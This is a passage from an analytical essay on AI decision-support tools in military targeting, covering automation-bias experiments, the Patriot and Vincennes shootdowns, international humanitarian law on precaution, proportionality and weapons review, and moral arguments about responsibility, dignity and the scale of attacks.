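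Deferring to the robot was more reasonable than Holbrook and colleagues' term for it, "overtrust", suggests. Participants didn't know that the advice was random, and nobody told them which answers were right. Someone who is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time should side with the robot, since it would be right in about 61% of their disagreements. The mistake was to assume that an untested machine was that good, even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

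### Cadets and targeting staff

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the original survey who had also attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. These estimates are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

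This is encouraging, but the cadets' training in AI may not have been the cause. Their measured background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Selection for West Point, other military training or the three years between the surveys could also explain the gap.

The cadets followed well-tested advisers more often than advisers still in testing (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. The "tested" advice was just as random as the other advice, so the cadets were trusting a claim they had no way to check. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see the cadets' preference as good calibration, which it would be in real life if the label were true.

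The West Point study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of the rounds analysed, and civilians in 45%. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion, because they seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and about four rounds in nine came with AI advice, which would give about 1,560 advised rounds. The analysis covers 1,592, but should have covered about half as many if it included only disagreements.

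Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians could stand in for the relatively junior staff who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ. The cadets' results are evidence against that. Targeting staff are also trained, often have more than a few seconds to decide, and may be able to consult other sources. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

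Other differences suggest real reviewers could do worse. The participants gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas a targeting officer often starts from the machine's answer. They worked for minutes rather than a 12-hour shift, and no commander was demanding more targets. The advice was also wrong half the time, so they had many more chances to become suspicious than somebody using software that is usually right.

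The experiments are therefore good evidence that many people defer to a machine they know little about, but they do not provide a value of *c* for a targeting cell. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its subjects were cadets, who are not yet officers. No comparable experiment with serving targeting staff, or with target lists from a language model, appears to be public.

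People may also react differently to a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. But people don't always know what influenced them, and a targeting tool's "military" label on a building looks like a fact rather than moral advice.

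### Patriot crews in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot system tracks missiles and aircraft by radar, classifies them, and can fire at them automatically. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, almost certainly successfully. It also shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The system had misclassified one aircraft as an anti-radar missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

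Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense. Two fatal mistakes in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 0.005%. But Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, so 18% of launches were at friendly aircraft. So a crew could see the system handle thousands of aircraft correctly and still be wrong to rely on it for launch decisions.

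The board found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when there is little time to decide, but it was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. Having an operator confirm targets was not enough to prevent errors. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, and an operator confirmed the wrong target. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

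Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado's loss, because the crews had little information that could contradict the software. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and some batteries had weak links even to their own headquarters. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss, but that other systems might have prevented it if they had worked.

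The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. But after the Tornado's loss, the Army had already introduced measures intended to put people firmly in charge, and Patriot still shot down the F-18.

The Navy's Aegis system has very similar automatic functions, but the Navy prefers people to make the decisions. Several sailors help identify an aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty. It also tells them to assume that a contact is an enemy if it does not give the correct friendly response and time is short. Even when people make the decisions, they may therefore be following a rule that makes mistakes more likely.

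### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing nearly 300 people. About seven minutes passed between the ship's radar detecting the airliner and the first missile hitting it. The captain had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes when he decided to fire.

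The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the crew's accounts with the ship's data tapes. The Aegis computer correctly recorded the civilian identification code that the airliner was transmitting. But a sailor using a separate readout saw a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The readout had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, because it kept receiving signals from the spot where the airliner had taken off unless someone adjusted it by hand. The sailor reported an F-14, and the crew began to treat the airliner as one.

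Another sailor checked the flight schedule but did not find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the suggestion.

In the last minute, a sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The tapes show that it was climbing the whole time and was at nearly 13,000 feet when the first missile left the launcher. The officer advising the captain passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the climb. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only as it fell after the missiles hit it.

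Navy medical experts suggested that "scenario fulfillment" had occurred, in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit their expectations. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, since the investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. It is not a clear case of algorithm aversion either. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Aegis identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It recorded the correct code and altitude, but military aircraft could also use the civilian code.

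Officials disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive.

The case also shows why a second approval may add little. The captain's superior agreed to the attack after telling the ship to warn the aircraft first, but had no live data link and relied on the Vincennes's own report of an F-14. Sailors on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, used their own equipment and concluded that the aircraft was a civilian flight. The frigate's captain also judged it no threat, but the attack went ahead.

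*Machine Failing* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, places more of the blame for such accidents on how the military develops and buys software, including a disconnect between its users and its contractors. The Vincennes case partly supports this. The ship's large screens could not show altitude, and the readout that produced the false F-14 identification did not follow the aircraft. Investigators recommended looking at both problems. Better displays might have prevented the mistake, but an officer who never looked at the altitude on one screen could also have missed it on another.

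### Possible remedies

Asking people to judge before they see the machine's answer should reduce anchoring, but it is not enough. In all the experiments with random advice, participants answered first, and many still changed their minds after seeing the advice. The method may still help, since none of the experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think before accepting AI advice reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals.

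If reviewers in targeting see only items that the software has flagged, they know how it classified them even if the label is hidden. A force could mix in unflagged items, but reviewers would then have more to examine.

The evidence for showing reviewers the machine's uncertainty is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were only about two percentage points more likely to switch their answers when the adviser was described as well tested instead of still in testing, and people still followed the robot despite its warning that it was fallible. A confidence score for each target might work better than a general warning, because reviewers could use it to decide where to spend their time. But the score would have to be accurate, and an outdated record can produce one that wrongly indicates high confidence.

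Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations of a machine's output can make misplaced trust more likely. The most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. This is a reason to be cautious about the explanations language models give for their rankings.

Planting test errors would let a force measure *c* without knowing which real targets are wrong. If supervisors add 50 false nominations to the queue and reviewers reject 30, *c* is about 60%, give or take 14 points. Regular tests would also expose reviewers to errors more often and give them feedback that they seldom get from real strikes. The evidence that this would improve vigilance is indirect and comes mainly from the finding that people rely too much on consistently accurate machines. The tests also cover only the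 kinds of mistake that supervisors think of. The force would need a reliable way to remove the false nominations, because any that reviewers approve could kill somebody.

The case for a second, independent source is stronger. If 70 of 100 wrong nominations look right in the file, a reviewer who catches the other 30 has a *c* of 0.3. Fresh surveillance that exposes half of the 70 would raise *c* to 0.65. The source has to be truly separate, and its findings have to reach the person deciding. The Sides had its own data, but the airliner was still shot down.

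Training probably helps, but its content matters. Patriot crews had been taught to trust their system, and the Vincennes's crew had training that the investigators considered adequate. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, but only randomly assigning similar officers to different courses could show which training works. One course could include regular work without the software, so that reviewers keep the skill they need to disagree with it.

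## The law of attacks applied to machine-made target lists

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires commanders to make a serious effort to avoid attacking civilians. It allows for honest mistakes, so a reviewer who misses an error has not necessarily broken the law. When a machine makes the target list, the dispute is over how much of the effort to avoid civilians people must make themselves.

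### The rules and the states they bind

Most of the rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

| Rule | Articles | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Distinction** | 48, 51, 52 | Attack only fighters, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities |
| **Doubt** | 50, 52 | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use |
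| **Precaution** | 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target, minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian |
| **Proportionality** | 51, 57 | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage |
| **Weapons review** | 36 | Determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances |

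An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Old data is therefore a legal problem as well as a practical one. The building in Minab may have been a military objective while it was part of the naval base, but that did not make it one after it became a school.

If several targets would bring a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Software that ranks targets only by military importance leaves staff to apply this rule.

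The Protocol binds 174 states, but not the United States or Israel. Customary law, the general practice that states accept as law, still binds both. Wolf (2025) writes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify targets is probably part of customary law and applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

The United States has changed its position on targets whose status is in doubt. In 2015 the Department of Defense's law of war manual denied that customary law presumes anyone to be a civilian. One reason was the concern that fighters would exploit such a presumption by hiding among civilians, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts recount in Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023). A July 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates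 that they are military objectives. It also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, as Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* explains.

The American wording is still more permissive than the Protocol's. Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The manual allows an attack despite some doubt if commanders act in good faith on the information they have, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians.

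Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, warned that the revision would create confusion about how to apply it, and targeting software adds to that confusion. If a score of 0.9 counts as information indicating that someone is a fighter, a single threshold could remove the presumption of civilian status for thousands of people at once. The good-faith requirement offers some protection, since an army would find it hard to defend lowering the threshold just because it had run out of targets.

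### How much doubt is too much

The law has to allow some doubt, or hardly any attack would be lawful. In the Galić case in 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the test that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, in the circumstances, to believe that the person is a combatant. Armed forces have used non-numerical phrases such as "reasonable certainty", "near certainty" and "substantial doubt".

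Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, argues in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) that no single threshold of certainty could work, because how sure an attacker must be depends on the time and intelligence available, the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do.

A simple model shows why the required certainty varies. Let *V* be the value of a correct strike, *H* the harm of a mistaken one on the same scale, and *p* the probability that the target is a fighter. On average, the strike does more good than harm only if

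*p* > *H* / (*V* + *H*)

The attacker needs to be more than 50% sure if a mistake would be as bad as a success would be good, and more than 90% sure if a mistake would be nine times as bad.

The law does not use this formula. If the target was valuable enough, the formula would allow an attack on somebody who was probably a civilian. In 2016 Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman proposed a minimum standard that would prevent this. A commander would have to presume that a person was a civilian if most of the evidence supported that conclusion, or if the commander was not "fairly confident" that the person was a lawful target.

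Under Schmitt's approach, an army should be most certain about its least valuable targets, because it has less to gain by taking a risk on them. Abraham's sources described the opposite in Gaza, and one defended skipping the work of building a case against junior militants.

A list can also be accurate on average while there is great doubt about particular people on it. Even if 90% of the list is correct, someone who scored just above the threshold may well be a civilian.

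A force can reasonably use a fixed threshold as a minimum, provided it has checked what the scores mean. But meeting the threshold cannot be enough, because a score doesn't reflect how urgent the attack is or whether a little more checking would resolve the doubt. The duty to verify is also separate from the rule on doubt. If a quick voice check would expose many mistakes and there is time for one, Article 57 requires it even if the score would otherwise be high enough.

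### The case against relying on a score

Critics of machine-made target lists make an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Verifying a target requires a person's judgement about that particular target.
2. A score is not such a judgement.
3. Nominal review does not add one.
4. An attack based on a score and nominal review therefore breaches the duty of precaution.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that the users of a system, not the system, must comply with the law. It warns against becoming a "human rubber stamp" who attacks on the software's output alone.

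The treaty's text partly supports the demand for judgement about each target. Article 57 places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must be people, and the duty applies to the objectives they are going to attack. But the article does not prescribe a method. If the law requires only that the attacker's belief was reasonable, a defender of these tools can argue that relying on a well-tested system is reasonable.

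Armies also make some legal judgements about whole groups. A force may declare an armed group hostile, which allows soldiers to attack its members without assessing each one's legal status. The soldiers must still positively identify each person as a member.

Wolf argues that armies must take precautions at every stage of targeting, and that some of these precautions do not depend on the final human operator. People first decide which groups are lawful targets, how to classify individuals and which features to use. The individuals then have to be classified, identified and located. The problems reported in Gaza arose at different stages. Counting civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives" was a mistake about who is a lawful target, while attacking a fighter's brother because he had the fighter's phone was a mistake of identification. A careful operator at the end of the process might catch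 the second mistake but could easily repeat the first.

Critics are right that a score is not a judgement, but commanders may still use it as evidence, as they may use an informant's tip. Whether somebody belongs to an armed group is largely a question of fact, and statistics can help to answer it. They are much less useful for deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, because civilians lose their protection only "for such time as" they do so. A score based on months of phone records cannot establish whether somebody is taking part at the time of an attack. The ICRC sensibly holds that users may draw on the output but must check it against all other information reasonably available.

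Nominal review adds little or nothing, for the reasons given earlier, but a quick final approval does not show that nobody verified the target. Israel says its critics should consider its whole targeting process, in which, it says, staff verify targets just as they would without AI. If an analyst has independently examined the evidence, a commander who signs in 20 seconds may be acting lawfully. If Abraham's sources are right that officers did not need to examine the evidence, no earlier check makes up for the brief approval. Most of this dispute is about the facts, so the legal disagreement is fairly narrow.

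### What "feasible" demands

Armies need to take only feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch cites another weapons treaty, which defines these as precautions that are practicable or practically possible given the circumstances, including "humanitarian and military considerations". A crew defending a base from a rocket can take far fewer precautions than an officer planning to bomb a house.

Human Rights Watch argues that a force should not be able to create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. This seems right as a general rule, but speed can be a military consideration. A surprise attack may destroy missile launchers before they can fire, and slowing it down could lead to deaths. The argument is strongest for fixed targets. The building in Minab had stood for years, and planners could have checked it before the war.

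*Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) reports that some American military lawyers are working out how the law would apply to a huge war against an enemy such as China. Such a war would leave far less time for each decision. But if the lawyers settle on a looser idea of what is feasible, it would be a poor guide for bombing one man's house at night.

Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, point out that technology can raise the legal standard a force has to meet by making extra precautions feasible. They describe a Department report to Congress about software that adds information on civilians to Maven, along with an AI assistant. In an Army exercise, the time needed to validate such information reportedly fell by 97%. At that rate, a check that used to take 100 minutes would take three, and a force would find it much harder to call the check infeasible.

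This is the best legal argument for these tools. The ICRC accepts a version of it and suggests building software to track civilians and recognise protective emblems. But nobody has independently verified the 97% figure, and a faster check is not necessarily accurate. The Department's centre for civilian protection, which developed the software, shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) argues that the protection of civilian infrastructure depends less on a tool's technical performance than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgement.

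The critics are therefore right about attacks that rest on a score and a nominal check when a proper check was feasible. Such an attack breaches the duty of precaution even if the target turns out to be a fighter, because the duty concerns what the attackers did beforehand. For the same reason, civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a breach. Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, according to Shoker and Dorsey, but one cannot tell from that total which attacks were unlawful.

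The UN fact-finding mission came close to testing the argument when it criticized the Minab strike under the "everything feasible" standard in Article 57. The mission did not need to show that an algorithm had made the mistake. But it is not a court, and no court appears to have ruled on an attack that came from a machine-made target list.

### Proportionality and preset limits on deaths

Attacking even a verified military target may be unlawful if too many civilians would die. Software can help estimate how many people are in a building and what a particular bomb would do to it. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and the ICRC accepts these estimates as one source of information for the commander.

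There is no agreed set of correct answers for training software to judge whether those casualties are excessive. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on timing. Destroying a bridge may be vital an hour before enemy tanks reach it and nearly useless after they have crossed. A developer could train software on strikes that commanders approved in the past, but it would learn what they had accepted, including any mistakes.

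*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI is making the law's vague terms more mechanical and objective. One advantage is that if a commander records that an attack will probably kill 12 civilians, investigators can later compare that figure with the actual toll. But Shoker and Dorsey warn that turning complex assessments into thresholds and predictions can steer commanders towards the option the machine selects.

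Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the war the Israeli army preset a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant whom Lavender had marked. For senior commanders, it reportedly authorised more than 100 on several occasions. The Israeli military says it assesses the expected civilian harm separately for each attack.

A limit can be a useful restraint if it sends the deadliest attacks to more senior officials, as in the 2018 American doctrine. Attacks below the limit still need their own assessment, and the legal problem arises when staff treat an attack as permitted because it falls below the limit.

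For example, an army with a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike may expect to kill 14 civilians if it bombs a junior militant at home. If the man walks to a checkpoint alone every morning, an attack there might kill nobody else, and the duty of precaution would require the army to wait if that is feasible. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, stresses that attackers must exhaust such precautions before and during the proportionality assessment.

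If waiting is not feasible, a commander still has to ask whether killing this man justifies 14 civilian deaths. For most junior fighters, it is hard to see how it could. The answer might be different if the man were about to fire a rocket into a crowded town, but a preset limit permits the attack in either case. The estimate of 14 may also be too low. Software that counts people by their phones, for instance, will miss most small children.

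A limit on civilian deaths in each attack does not limit the total. With a limit of 15 deaths per attack, 1,000 attacks could kill 15,000 civilians without anyone having decided that the military gains justified any of those deaths.

### Legal reasons drafted by a language model

Current language models could also easily write the legal justification for an attack, but it is unclear whether American forces have used one to do so. The Decoder relays a Guardian report from March 2026 that Palantir's system in Iran used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. But CSIS's detailed account of Maven describes only one legal task for language models, which is helping staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

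For each target, the model might write a page that sets out the evidence, applies the rules and concludes that the attack is lawful. A military lawyer then signs it. This is a hard case because the reasoning may be good and a person has formally approved it.

Having someone else write the draft is not inherently wrong, since senior lawyers already sign memos written by junior lawyers. A model could flag a clinic mentioned in an appendix that a tired lawyer missed, and it could draft memos on all 1,000 targets on a list when the lawyers would have time for only 50.

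But a draft can apply the law correctly to false facts. If a model had received only the outdated record for Minab, it would probably have concluded that a Revolutionary Guard facility was a military objective. A junior lawyer could have made the same mistake, but could also have called an analyst to ask when anyone had last looked at the site. A model with access to other databases might have found the analyst's note from 2019. The risk of such a mistake depends largely on whether the model can search for evidence against the attack or only write up the file.

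*WARBENCH* (2026) offers some evidence of how well language models follow the law, based on tests in 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest compliance score, 92%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that can run on portable devices, scored 31%. The most common violations were disproportionate force (38% of violations) and attacks on protected sites (27%). A model's tendency to refuse military requests did not predict how lawfully it behaved when it did answer.

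Newer models may do better. The scores also depend on the testers' view of what is disproportionate, which lawyers often dispute. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) introduces another benchmark, which measures how often models choose civilian or dual-use targets in simulated conflicts. Both benchmarks test models' decisions, but neither shows whether a lawyer reading a model's reasons would notice that they were wrong.

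The lawyer's work matters more than who wrote the first draft. A lawyer who asks the model for the best case against the attack, checks the date of every important fact and then reaches a conclusion is using it as a tool. At the pace one targeting officer reported with Maven, the lawyer would have 45 seconds for each page. The file would contain legal reasons that nobody had weighed, and it might look more convincing to an investigator than a file with no reasons.

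Independent lawyers matter more if models write the drafts. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Hegseth removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Shoker and Dorsey report that he also ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps during the war with Iran. A lawyer who fears for their job may be less willing to reject a confidently worded draft that supports what a commander wants to do.

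### Whether the software needs a weapons review

Article 36 requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The ICRC says that states must review decision-support software if it is part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use a weapon. It recommends reviewing other software that supports decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice. A state could argue, however, that targeting software is just an information system because it does not injure anyone by itself.

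The broader view makes sense for a tool that scores people for attack, because lowering its threshold can change who is killed as surely as altering a missile's guidance. The case for reviewing software that summarises intelligence is weaker, since maps and spreadsheets also inform attacks. But a summary can also narrow the choice of targets, and software that does this should be reviewed too.

Passing a review would not make every use of the software lawful. A careful enough person can use almost any decision-support tool lawfully, so reviewers will seldom have grounds to ban one. They can do more good by attaching conditions, such as a minimum threshold or a requirement for evidence from a second source. The ICRC also wants reviewers to consider automation bias, and to repeat the review whenever a force uses the software in a new way or a modification alters its function or effects. By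 that standard, replacing Claude with another language model in Maven would probably require a new review.

Article 36 does not bind the United States or Israel, and it is disputed whether customary law imposes the same duty. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

A review also needs test results, which may not exist. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the safety tests that AI companies use to decide whether to release a model do not cover the law of war or military decision support. They argue that states should test the model together with its data, its users, the chain of command and the pace of work. Human Rights Watch says that even good tests only partly show how AI systems fail, and that withdrawing a system after it has failed in battle is not an adequate safeguard.

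Suppliers cannot do all of this for the state. ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) agrees that early design choices, such as selecting training data, affect whether a force can use a tool lawfully, but warns that states may rely too heavily on suppliers to deliver a lawful product. Before the Minab strike, reviewing only Palantir's software could have missed the outdated record, and reviewing only the database could have missed that some staff were relying on the software to catch such errors.

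## Moral objections and the question of responsibility

A targeting tool could pass a weapons review and still be wrong to use. Critics object that nobody is responsible for the targets a machine selects, that using it violates the dignity of the people killed, that it leads to more killing overall, and that people are killed for resembling others. Philosophers developed the first two objections about autonomous weapons, but both are also relevant to target lists.

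### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them as prisoners would be too great a burden. If a person did this, it would be a war crime.

1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold somebody responsible for each death.
2. The people who built or launched a truly autonomous weapon do not control its choices, so it is unfair to blame them.
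3. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment.
4. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

The first premise rests on what we owe the dead and their families. If nobody answers for a killing, Sparrow writes, we treat the enemy "like vermin". Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. The closest comparison to such weapons is child soldiers, who make choices that adults do not fully control but are too young to bear full blame.

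The second premise is much weaker for today's weapons. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and remains responsible if it does. Sparrow agrees, and applies the argument to machines that act on their own beliefs and desires, which is not a plausible description of a Harpy or of Lavender. For simpler systems, *The Start Button Problem* (2025) offers the natural reply that the commander chose to switch the weapon on and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

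That makes the commander responsible for taking the risk, but not always to blame for the result. If the risk was reasonable, a death may be nobody's fault, but somebody can still have a duty to explain it and compensate the family. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept this responsibility in advance, like signing a blank cheque. Signing cannot make someone guilty of a death they could not have prevented, but it would give the relatives somebody to question, and the signatory might examine the system more carefully beforehand.

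Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that responsibility is shared across the whole chain of command. This approach suits target lists well, because different people make the choices behind them. Designers are to blame if they are negligent, but if they disclose a weakness, much of the responsibility passes to whoever uses the system anyway. Commanders answer for the threshold and for the time they allow for review. The state can pay compensation without anyone proving that a particular officer was guilty. In a 2013 UN report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for more emphasis on the responsibility of states. He doubted that victims could afford to sue a manufacturer in a foreign country, and suggested recording every lethal attack so that investigators could examine it afterwards.

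Sharing responsibility can also make it easier to deny. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes an account by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan of how this already happens without AI. In their account, the analyst feels that the commander demanded an unrealistic estimate of casualties, while the commander believes that the analyst's information was good. When software is involved, both can also blame the software.

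### Proving criminal intent

Criminal guilt is harder to establish than moral responsibility. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the court reaffirmed a strict reading of this rule in the Katanga case, so knowingly taking a risk is not enough.

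Suppose an officer approves an attack on a man because the software gives a 90% chance that he is a fighter, and he turns out to be a baker. The officer took a 10% risk of killing a civilian but meant to kill a fighter. If the officer approves 50 such attacks and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 targets are fighters is only about 0.5%, so the officer can be almost certain that at least one is a civilian. A prosecutor could argue that this amounts to knowledge, but the officer could reply that each attack was aimed at a fighter. Bo notes that war crimes of this kind require direct intent.

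A lower standard might not be enough either. The tribunal in the Galić case accepted recklessness, but a reckless person has to be aware of the risk. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an earlier article by Bo, which found that people working with these machines would often not meet even the lower standards, because the software changes what they know and notice. An officer who trusts the score completely may not think the attack is risky. Automation bias could therefore reduce the chance of a conviction as well as making a wrongful attack more likely.

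Prosecutors could instead pursue the commander who set the threshold or the 20-second routine. Commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were going to commit crimes and failed to stop them. But software is not a subordinate, and if the officers who approved the names lacked criminal intent, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) uses Gaza as its case study and proposes that judges adapt command responsibility and the rules on accessories rather than adopt strict liability, which would punish people regardless of intent. Bo expects the law to move towards punishing failures to supervise.

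Courts have had little chance to decide these questions. As of May 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime involving AI targeting. Bo also warns that courts could blame the wrong person. As aircraft became more automated, pilots were still held responsible for accidents, although they controlled less of the flight. A junior officer with 20 seconds for each name could likewise be held responsible for decisions they had little control over.

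Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that some deaths caused by autonomous weapons will go unpunished but points out that deaths caused by soldiers' honest mistakes already do. On this view, the accountability gap matters only if machines widen it. The comparison is fair for a single mistake but less convincing for a procedure that repeats the mistake for thousands of people while every officer involved remains innocent.

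### Dignity

Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that people have a duty not to let a machine decide to use lethal force. Heyns defended a similar view and later called such a killing "death by algorithm" (Heyns, 2017).

1. It is wrong to kill a person by the decision of something that cannot grasp what killing is.
2. Software cannot grasp it.
3. When an autonomous weapon attacks, software has made the decision.
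4. Such attacks are therefore wrong, even if they kill fewer people.

This objection applies to the targeting of enemy fighters as well as civilians. Heyns considers it overriding, meaning that if the argument is right, no level of accuracy could justify the weapon.

Artillery is a possible counterexample to the third premise. A shell has no understanding, and the gunner may never see the people it kills. Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner decided to attack a particular place, but so did the officer who sent an anti-radar munition into a small area containing one radar. The premise applies much better to a drone that searches a whole province for people to attack.

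The objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity also applies to landmines, because nobody chooses who steps on one. Heyns accepts this and gives it as one of the reasons for banning mines. That position is consistent, but a mine needs no software, so the objection is not specific to AI. Sharkey (2018) points out that other weapons also compromise human dignity and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on this argument alone.

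The victim may also be unable to tell whether a person or the machine was in control. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) describes a drone that can fly under remote control or by itself. After it kills someone, only the operator knows which mode it was in. The article concedes that this does not settle whether autonomous killing violates the victim's dignity, since a peeping Tom violates people's privacy even if nobody finds out.

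A better reply is to ask what the people at risk would choose. A family living near a missile launcher might face a 2% chance of death if a person selects the targets and a 1% chance if a machine does. Most families would surely choose the machine. Anyone who still thinks the machine is worse should give them a reason. Merely asserting that it threatens dignity begs the question, as Lim (2019) observes in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*.

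Heyns argues that somebody should have to deliberate about each life and feel the weight of taking it, because societies that stop feeling that weight may kill more easily. This is the most persuasive form of the objection, but it applies as much to an officer who approves names without thinking about them as it does to a drone.

### More attacks, each more accurate

The objection about scale doesn't depend on what machines can understand.

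1. Software makes it much cheaper to nominate a target.
2. When nominations are cheap, forces attack targets that they would once have left alone.
3. The additional attacks can kill more civilians than better accuracy saves.
4. A more accurate tool can therefore increase the total harm.

Suppose a force has 10,000 staff hours a month for preparing targets. Software cuts the work on each target from 100 hours to 10 and civilian deaths per attack by three-quarters.

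| | By hand | Software, same targets | Software, all available hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks a month** | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Civilian deaths per attack** | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Civilian deaths a month** | 200 | 50 | 500 |

The software saves 150 lives a month if the force attacks the same targets as before. If the force uses all its staff hours, it makes 900 additional attacks, which kill 450 people and bring total deaths to two and a half times what they were before the software. With these numbers, civilians are worse off whenever the number of attacks more than quadruples.

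The second premise is open to challenge because an army need not use its spare capacity this way. It may run out of aircraft first, or spend the time saved on checking. In Gaza, however, the army could hardly have pursued junior militants at the reported pace if officers had still built the case against each person by hand.

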